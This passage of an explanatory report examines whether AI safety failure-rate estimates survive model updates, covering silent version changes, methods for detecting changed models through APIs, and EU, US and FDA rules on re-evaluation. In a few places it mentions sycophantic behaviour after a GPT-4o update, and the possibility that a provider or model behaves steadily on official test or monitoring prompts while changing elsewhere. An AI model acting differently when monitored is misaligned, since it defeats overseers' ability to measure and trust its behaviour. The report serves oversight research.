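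### Updates trained to avoid negative flips

Developers who train their own models can try to prevent negative flips as well as count them. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found them in text classifiers even after the slightest changes to the training process. The researchers aimed to make the new model as accurate as possible while keeping negative flips below a limit. They approximated this with distillation, training the new model to imitate the old one. Combining several new models also reduced the flips. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that averaging the weights of several models into one works equally well and requires running only one model.

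*MUSCLE* (2024) applied the idea to language models. It found negative flips on more than 60% of test items in some updates, but the highest counts came from summarization, where even a small drop in a continuous score can count as a flip. Updates that brought smaller gains tended to cause more flips. Training an extra component to stay compatible with the old model reduced flips by up to about 40%, mostly in those updates.

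Such a constraint is harder to apply to the training that makes a model helpful and safe. *FlipGuard* (2024) points out that the quality of a free-form response is difficult to determine, unlike a classifier's answer, which is definitely right or wrong. A developer can protect only the good behaviour that the training process can recognize.

*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a more limited kind of update, in which the model either keeps its old answer or declines to answer. The only possible negative flip is then a correct answer that the model now withholds, and the researchers limit how many correct answers it may lose this way. If declining does not count as a failure, such an update cannot raise the failure rate, for the same reason that a filter that only blocks responses cannot.

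The insurance company cannot use most of these methods because it has no access to the model's weights. It can keep the old model as a fallback for as long as the provider offers it. Sheng and Lu tested a partial version of this, sending the 10% of requests with the highest estimated risk of a negative flip to the old model. This fixed some flips but also lost correct answers from the new model. Only one of the three cases they discuss had a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, or about three problems on a test of 164 coding problems. They also chose the risk measure after seeing the results.

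Once the provider withdraws the previous version, the company needs another fallback, such as a model from a different provider or a plan to send questions to staff. It should test that fallback too, before it is needed.

### Failures that nobody has listed

A regression test catches a failure only if one of its questions provokes the failure and the judge recognizes it. OpenAI's launch tests for GPT-4o, for example, did not measure sycophancy. A fresh set of questions may provoke new failures, because it may contain requests that nobody thought of, but it does not help the judge recognize them. A judge that checks only whether the assistant describes the policy correctly will pass an accurate answer that also encourages a customer to exaggerate a claim.

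The company can have staff read a random sample of the successor's answers without a checklist and note anything that seems wrong. If they read 300 and find nothing, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the rate of all failures they would have recognized, including kinds nobody had listed. They can also read the pairs of answers that differ most between the two versions. This is a better way to find new behaviour, but it doesn't give a failure rate.

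Neither method can show that an old bound on the rate of a rare failure still holds for a new version. A comparison on a few thousand questions, like a short retest of a final checkpoint, can rule out only a very large increase in that rate.

Releasing the successor gradually provides more trials, at some risk to customers. If the company receives 10,000 questions a day and sends 5% of them to the successor for a week, the successor gives 3,500 answers. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 answers has a 97% chance of happening at least once in that time, but the company learns of it only if a customer complains or somebody reads the answer.

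## Knowing whether the served version is the evaluated one

Judging whether an old failure-rate estimate still applies requires knowing which version the estimate came from and which version is running now. When a model runs on the provider's machines, customers usually have little evidence of its version except the model's name.

### One name, ten models

The Chinese developer DeepSeek offered a model called deepseek-chat through its API. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) records ten upgrades under that name between 17 May 2024 and 1 December 2025, at intervals of one week to five months. Each time, software that called deepseek-chat switched to the new model without its owners changing anything.

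Suppose a tester had measured the failure rate of deepseek-chat for 30 days, starting on 10 September 2025. DeepSeek-V3.1 would have given the answers for the first 12 days, V3.1-Terminus for the next 7 and V3.2-Exp for the last 11, so the combined failure rate would not describe any of the three.

DeepSeek announced these upgrades with names and dates, so they were not silent. The announcements included benchmark gains but no rates of harmful answers. A customer who read them would know that an old safety estimate was in doubt, but not whether the failure rate had risen or fallen.

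DeepSeek scheduled the model name deepseek-chat to end in July 2026, but it can also change which model its newer names refer to. On 31 July it moved deepseek-v4-flash to a version with new post-training, while its app kept the old model. In September it retired that version and sent requests for deepseek-v4-flash to another model, V4.1 Flash.

Customers can avoid such changes by pinning a snapshot. Anthropic's *Models overview* recommends this for products in use, because the company typically moves an alias within a week of releasing a new snapshot. A model's name may not show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias, but claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot. Anthropic's *Get a Model* describes an API request that returns the snapshot an alias points to.

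Pinning fixes the weights but not the rest of the system. Anthropic says that request routing, safety classifiers and sampling software can change under a fixed name, occasionally with minor effects on behaviour. Even a small change to a classifier can change the rate of rare failures a lot. Suppose a model writes a harmful answer once in 10,000 requests and a filter blocks 99% of them. One request in a million then gets a harmful answer. If the provider adjusts the filter to block fewer harmless answers and it now catches only 95% of the harmful ones, the failure rate is five times as high under the same pinned name.

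### What nine providers publish

Abraham and Bucknall examined how far outsiders can trace a model from its safety report to the service being sold. They scored nine companies that offer their own models and seven hosts, which run models made by others. Their scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, change logs and safety reports, plus four for hosts only. One rater answered all of them from public documents and ordinary API access, and a co-author then audited the evidence for each score.

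| What outsiders can find | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Quantitative safety metrics | 7 |
| Documentation of a snapshot that customers can pin | 5 |
| A central list of the snapshots behind aliases | 2 |
| A safety report that names a pinned snapshot as the one evaluated | 1, partly |
| A way to match a served response to its evaluation | 0 |

Most of these companies publish safety results but do not tie them to a particular snapshot. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports results for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, but does not specify which of the API's dated snapshots, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, produced them.

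Anthropic gets partial credit for stating in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that the tests used the final released snapshot, although some capability scores are the highest from several snapshots. An outsider still has only the company's word that the API serves the tested snapshot with the same system prompt and filters.

The chatbots that most people use are even harder to trace. Seven of the nine companies run one, and none of the seven discloses which dated snapshot its chatbot uses at a given time.

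The zeros in this study are probably more reliable than the overall scores, because the researchers searched specifically for counterexamples to them. But nobody repeated the scoring independently. The study also measured only what companies disclose, so a company could keep excellent internal records of its versions and still score zero.

### One model on several hosts

The same model can also differ from host to host. By default, Microsoft's Azure service runs OpenAI's models with content filters that OpenAI's own API does not have. Together AI serves OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while Groq serves the same weights at a precision it does not disclose.

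A much stronger link is feasible. Replicate, another host, identifies each deployment by a content hash, a short code computed from the files that changes if even one bit of them changes. An evaluator can record the hash during a test, and a customer can later request the version with that hash. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at any other company in their sample.

The customer still has to trust Replicate to run the files that the hash identifies, since nobody can compute the hash from the model's replies. Cryptographic proofs could reduce that need for trust, but they are slow. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites a method that takes several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. A customer can avoid the problem by running an open model on its own machines, if it can afford to.

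### Detecting a change from the answers

Outsiders who cannot verify the version can at least check whether the model's responses have changed. Because answers vary at random, *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two samples of answers to the same prompts, such as samples from two dates, rather than two single answers.

They measure the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both have the same token. They then average over pairs of answers and calculate

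M = (similarity within the old sample) + (similarity within the new sample) − 2 × (similarity between the samples)

Suppose the old answers match each other at 20 of 50 positions on average, the new answers match each other at 22, and an old answer matches a new one at 15. Then M is 20 + 22 − 2 × 15 = 12. If the model had not changed, M would be close to zero. A permutation test reshuffles the answers between the two samples to check whether chance could produce an M of 12.

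In simulations with 25 prompts, ten answers to each and a 5% false-alarm rate, this test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for quantised or watermarked models. It was much less likely to detect a model when the only change was rounding to 16 bits. It detected ordinary fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

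Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (particular models on particular hosts) that offered Meta's Llama models in 2024. Eleven gave different responses from the weights that Meta had published, and each audit cost less than a dollar. (Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, a connection that the paper discloses.)

Some APIs return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text, which makes detection much cheaper. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues repeatedly sent the single letter "x" and recorded the log-probabilities of possible first tokens in the reply. These vary slightly even between identical requests, so the researchers compared averages. But only 23% of the endpoints available to them through OpenRouter, which gives access to many hosts, return these probabilities.

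*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses few tokens and needs only the model's text output. The method searches for prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the output, so that at temperature zero the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time.

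The method uses five such prompts and takes three new answers to each. If nothing has changed and both tokens are equally likely, three answers to one prompt will all begin with the same token 25% of the time. The probability of this happening by chance on all five prompts is about 1 in 1,000.

The table compares the methods on small open models that the researchers changed by fine-tuning, pruning or adding noise. The score is the probability that a method rates a changed model more suspicious than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

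| Method | What it needs | Score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test on answers | Text | 0.67 | $146 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | Text | 0.88 | $332 |
| Nearly tied tokens | Text | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| Log-probabilities | Token probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |

The result for nearly tied tokens comes from a later version of the benchmark with more models, so it is only roughly comparable with the others. The smallest change the last two methods detected was a single step of fine-tuning on one example, for which the tied-token method scored 0.87. The log-probability method had more difficulty detecting fine-tuning with LoRA. In one small model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step.

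The researchers also tried both methods on commercial services. They tracked log-probabilities on 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When asked about earlier suspected changes, the hosts Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details.

The tied-token method flagged 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. One flag matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected the name of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Nobody outside the companies knows what happened in most of the other cases, or whether some were false alarms.

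Detection is easier when a reseller secretly replaces one model with another. *KBF* (2026) reports detecting all 155 such substitutions in its tests, with no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. With so few comparisons, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 17%. A provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper model is harder to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that legitimate differences in temperature or default system prompts also change the responses, so a test has to distinguish them from a substitution.

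### A detected change and a changed failure rate

An alarm from one of these methods does not show that the model has become less safe. The methods react to new hardware and serving software as well as to new weights, and the log-probability method cannot distinguish between these causes. In one suspected change, the tokens' text changed but their probabilities did not, probably because the host had made a superficial change to how it converted tokens to text.

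The size of a detected difference is also a poor measure of its effect. When Gao and colleagues compared endpoints on a set of coding problems, the distance between two endpoints' answers explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. It could explain even less of the variation in how much their rates of a rare failure differ.

A failure rate can also rise without triggering an alarm. If an update raises the rate of a dangerous answer from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 and changes nothing else, a sample of 250 answers has at most about a 2.5% chance of containing one, and even then that single answer would hardly affect the average.

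Few weight updates are that narrow, so the letter "x" can reveal fine-tuning on unrelated conversations. The check is more likely to miss a change to a filter. A filter for weapon instructions will let the reply to "x" through whether it blocks 99% or 95% of harmful answers, so the check would not detect the fivefold rise in the earlier example. It can also miss routing faults. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, a daily check of 15 requests has only an 11% chance of including at least one of them.

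If a sensitive method detects no change for months, that is good evidence that the weights are the same, but much weaker evidence that the filters are. A detected change is a reason to repeat the safety tests.

Outsiders may have trouble running either kind of check. Only three of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall studied clearly permit benchmarking in their terms of service. Cohere's terms explicitly restrict it, and five others have clauses about competing products that could cover it. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues add that a provider could recognise monitoring requests and answer them consistently while changing the model for everyone else, though it would risk its reputation if caught.

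### Reasons for not announcing every change

When a provider changes a model to fix a newly found jailbreak, it can announce a new version number and date without describing the repair, and add the details later. This addresses the security argument against disclosing every change, which is that a detailed notice could help attackers find similar weaknesses or exploit the same weakness in other systems. A content hash also identifies a version without revealing what is in it.

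Another concern is that disclosure could delay urgent changes. Nebius AI told Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues that it makes changes regularly, and a provider that has to stop an attack immediately cannot wait for a review of its announcement. This is a good reason not to require advance notice, but a weak one for keeping no public record. Software can log changes as they happen, and Abraham and Bucknall's proposal would give providers a fixed period to report changes to components such as filters.

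The objection from commercial secrecy is harder to answer, because details of routing and precision can reveal how a provider keeps its costs down. But Together AI publishes the precision of its models, so at least one company can do business without keeping precision secret. Abraham and Bucknall also expect providers to resist detailed disclosure rules because such rules would raise compliance costs, expose companies to more audits and leave them less freedom to make changes.

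If some details are too sensitive to publish, a provider could publish only a version identifier and show the full record to an auditor in confidence. The auditor could then check whether the published failure rate came from the version on sale, without customers learning how the system works.

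## Rules on when a changed model must be evaluated again

When a law or company policy requires new tests after only some changes to a model, the developer can keep using the old failure-rate estimate after other changes, even if nobody has checked that it still holds. Every trigger for new tests therefore rests on an assumption about which changes leave the estimate accurate. Current rules and proposals use four kinds of trigger.

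| Trigger | The developer must test again when | Assumption about all other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | the change used more than a set amount of training computation | Little training means little change in the failure rate |
| Capability | the model can do more than before | A model that is no more capable is no more dangerous |
| Drift | responses to a fixed set of prompts have changed by more than a set amount | A harmful change will show up in those responses |
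| Component | the developer edits or replaces a listed part of the system | Parts not on the list do not matter |

A developer can check a compute or component trigger from its own records, before anyone runs the changed model. Checking a capability or drift trigger requires a short test to decide whether a long one is necessary, and a short test will usually miss a change in the rate of a rare failure.

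### The EU's rules for systems and for other companies' models

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models inside them. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, must assess whether their systems meet the Act's requirements before selling them. They must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change not planned for in the first assessment that either affects whether the system meets the requirements or alters its intended purpose.

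It can be hard to tell whether a change affects compliance without testing the changed system. In June 2026, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, noted that the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on the term "substantial modification".

Most of these duties do not apply yet. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on sale by the date that applies to them will generally be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This gives owners of older systems a reason to keep changes small or to understate their size.

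Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model takes on a provider's legal duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate how much computation the original took, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for the most advanced models and a third of 10²³ for others.

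The Commission expects a modification of this size to change a model significantly, in ways the original provider could not have foreseen. That may well be true, but smaller modifications are not necessarily safe. In its guidelines, which are not binding, the Commission calls the threshold indicative and acknowledges that few current modifications may reach it. The Commission's *General FAQ* presents this as an advantage, because most companies that fine-tune a model will avoid a provider's obligations. The threshold was designed to divide legal duties between companies, and it is a poor guide to whether an old safety estimate still holds.

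Under these guidelines, everything a provider does to its own model after the main pretraining run starts, including later post-training, is part of the same model's lifecycle and does not create a new model. Providers of the most advanced models must assess their models' risks throughout that lifecycle.

### How the Code of Practice treats updates

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes that assessment in more detail. Companies can use this voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act. The Code's safety chapter covers only models that could pose systemic risks, such as helping with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The experts who led the drafting assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these obligations, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

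Companies that sign the Code agree to two levels of testing. They run light, often automated evaluations at trigger points, which they choose and justify themselves and can define by time, training compute, stage of development or user access. They carry out a full assessment before first release, and again if they have reasonable grounds to believe that a change has materially undermined their case that the risks are acceptable.

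Such grounds include further post-training, new tools, more computation per answer and serious incidents. They also include improved evaluation methods, so an estimate can go out of date even if the model has not changed. If the grounds arise from a deliberate change, the company must finish the full assessment before releasing it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also reads the Code as requiring the full process before a significant update.

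The Code explicitly allows a company to carry over the parts of earlier assessments that are "still appropriate". But Abraham and Bucknall point out that governance frameworks rarely tie terms such as "material change" to clear behavioural thresholds. A company that expects an update to be harmless has no obvious reason to think the update undermines its old case, so it may never run the tests that would reveal a problem.

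A time limit offers some protection against this. Companies must send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip the update if the model's capabilities, behavioural tendencies and access to tools have not changed, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

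The AI Office can now ask for evidence of all this. It gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The exemption for similarly safe models is a legal version of the argument that a successor is no worse than its predecessor. For each kind of systemic risk, the company must meet three conditions:

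- It foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
- It knows of no difference in design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk.

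A model that meets these conditions for a risk does not need independent outside evaluation for that risk. The company must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and what it does not know about the reference model.

The benchmark condition treats lower scores as reassuring. This makes sense if the main danger comes from the model's capabilities, but it works badly for failures that depend on what the model tends to do. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 100 harmless examples, its knowledge score fell while harmful answers became far more common, so the lower score would have been falsely reassuring. The condition about known differences should catch such a change, but only if the company has measured refusals in the new model.

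The rules on reference models limit how far small increases in risk can accumulate. A reference model must have gone through the full assessment with an acceptable result, unless it was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 and there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. If a model loses its status as a safe reference, the company has six months to find another or complete the tests it skipped.

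### State laws and company policies in the United States

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the largest models to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report. The law does not define "substantially modified version", but each large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a report.

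A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The fines give developers an incentive to write a vague criterion, which is harder to violate. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will probably have the same problem because lawmakers amended it to follow California's approach closely.

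The companies' own policies used to tie new tests to specific increases in compute. Anthropic's original policy called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that also counts gains in training efficiency. OpenAI's first framework set the threshold at a twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's aimed for tests after every sixfold increase. These thresholds suited a period when most progress came from larger training runs, but none would have covered an edited system prompt.

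Later versions of the frameworks rely more on judgement about capability. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 applies to an updated deployment if the deployment could plausibly reach a danger threshold that existing safeguards do not address, or if its conditions change so much that the old reports no longer reasonably fit. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 calls for another risk assessment if a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. Anthropic built version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, around regular risk reports.

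Capability triggers of this kind leave developers a lot of discretion. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks, as they stood in 2025, against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic had the highest, 34%. Most companies used phrases such as "as appropriate" for important decisions, and some had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. Most also scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. This matters because an update can cause a kind of failure that the previous version never showed. The scores measure only written commitments, and a company may do more in practice than it promises.

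### Changes approved in advance

For medical devices that use AI, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) instead lets manufacturers get planned changes approved in advance. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device. The plan describes the expected changes, how each will be made and tested, and the likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device passes the tests. Other significant changes still need a new application.

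For example, the maker of a program that finds lung tumours in X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new types of scanner. The plan could require each retrained version to find at least 92% of the tumours in 2,000 new images, with no more false alarms than before. The FDA approves this test in advance rather than assuming that the old results apply to the retrained versions.

The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that keep learning after sale. Changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

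This would work for a general chatbot only if the developer could describe the effects of a change before making it. The maker of the X-ray program knows which outputs retraining can affect, because the program only marks tumours. But training a chatbot on insecure code changed its answers about marriage and politics. A plan that permits "fine-tuning on customer service conversations" describes the training data but doesn't limit the side effects.

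The plan would also need a stable set of test inputs, which is hard to define for a chatbot because users can ask about anything. The tests would have to include enough trials to limit the rate of the failures that matter. If the plan requires 95% confidence that the chatbot recommends a dangerous drug dose at most once in 100,000 answers, each update needs about 300,000 trials without such a failure, unless the developer uses a more efficient method such as importance sampling. Approval in advance would remove the wait for a regulator but would not reduce this testing. The regulator would also need a way to confirm that the version on sale was the one that passed.

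Some changes to a chatbot do meet these conditions. If a developer restores an earlier version exactly, including its system prompt and filters, the old estimate applies again as long as users still ask the same kinds of questions. Adding a filter that only blocks responses also qualifies. A plan could also allow switching between a few system prompts that the developer has already tested in full.

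### A proposal with three triggers

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing "material change" with three triggers, each with its own consequence.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in benchmark scores, a significant change in refusals on a fixed set of safety tests, or a new dangerous ability | Repeat the full evaluation |
| Drift | Responses to a large set of prompts move beyond a calibrated threshold | Update the documentation |
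| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, routing, tools, retrieval, computation per answer or tokenizer | Record and disclose it within a fixed time |

The capability trigger is broader than usual because it includes refusals. The component trigger covers changes that a compute threshold does not, and providers can apply it with little effort because it requires a log entry instead of a test.

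Abraham and Bucknall describe their thresholds as illustrative and leave open which behaviours should count and how much drift is too much. They also warn that providers might train their models to stay steady on the official prompts while behaviour changes elsewhere. Rotating the prompts, or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, would reduce this problem but not remove it. The proposal fits hosted models best, since anyone can modify an open model after downloading it. Abraham and Bucknall also propose legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith, because providers' terms of service could otherwise prevent anyone from checking the disclosures.

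### Three changes, four triggers

The table shows whether each of the four basic kinds of trigger would have required new tests after three changes from earlier sections: the sycophantic GPT-4o update, the July 2025 change to Grok's instructions, and the fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmless examples.

| Trigger | GPT-4o update | Grok change | Light fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third of the original compute | Almost certainly not | No | No |
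| Gain in capability | Probably not | No | No |
| Drift on a fixed set of prompts | Probably | Only with suitable prompts | Probably |
| Any change to weights or instructions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The fine-tune falls far below the compute trigger. For a given model, training computation is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. If each example had 200 tokens, five passes over 100 examples would come to 100,000 tokens. Meta trained the original model on about 15 trillion tokens, so the one-third threshold is about 5 trillion, or 50 million times as many. The Grok change involved no training, so it doesn't meet the trigger either.

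Whether a drift trigger detects a change depends on the test prompts. Grok's revived instructions told it to match the tone of the thread it was replying to, so its answers to polite test questions might have changed little. A test through the API could have missed the change altogether if the instructions applied only to the bot on X.

The results differ under Abraham and Bucknall's proposal. The fine-tune would require a full evaluation because refusals collapsed, but only if someone ran the safety tests that would reveal the collapse. The Grok change would require a disclosure, and a full evaluation only if the safety tests also showed a significant change. The GPT-4o update would probably require only new documentation, since it changed the model's tone more than its refusals or abilities, and the list of components does not include the weights.

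The EU's Code might not have covered the GPT-4o update either, had it been in force. Every signatory must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The update's flattery does not clearly belong to any of them. The Code also lists public mental health among further risks to consider, so a cautious company could have assessed flattery on that basis.

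A re-evaluation trigger alone would not have stopped the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI's launch tests did not measure sycophancy. A trigger might have helped more with Grok, because testing a few dozen replies to hostile threads could have exposed the problem before the public saw it.

### The cost of testing every change

The component trigger is the only one that covers all three changes, but requiring a full evaluation for each change would also delay safety fixes. Under the Code, at least 20 business days (about four weeks) is appropriate for most evaluations. If OpenAI had waited that long to make its emergency edit to GPT-4o's system prompt, users would have had the more flattering version for longer.

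Suppose a newly discovered jailbreak produces 40 harmful answers a day, and the developer has a fix. One fix in 20 causes a new problem that goes unnoticed for a week. The table shows the expected number of harmful answers under three policies, ignoring the time needed to repair a fix that fails its test.

| Testing before release | A bad fix causes 1,000 a day | A bad fix causes 10,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
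| None | 350 | 3,500 |
| One day, catches half of bad fixes | 215 | 1,790 |
| Four weeks, catches all of them | 1,120 | 1,120 |

A short test is best if a bad fix would do moderate damage, and the full test is best if it would do severe damage. The numbers are invented, but the amount of testing should probably depend on how much harm the fix could do as well as on how urgent it is. A developer can also release a fix after a short test, then run the full evaluation and withdraw the fix if necessary.

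Exemptions for small changes have the opposite problem, because the changes add up, as they do with repeated non-inferiority tests. A company that fine-tunes a model four times, each time with 10% of the original computation, has used 40% in total, but no single round reaches the one-third threshold.

A regulator can limit this by measuring each change against the last fully evaluated version instead of the most recent one, and by requiring a full evaluation after a fixed time regardless of the short tests' results. The second measure matters more for rare failures, because a short test would not detect even a doubling of their rate. It is also less of a burden than it seems, since a developer that updates its model every week could cover 26 updates with one full evaluation every six months. In the worst case, though, a dangerous change could stay in use for almost six months.
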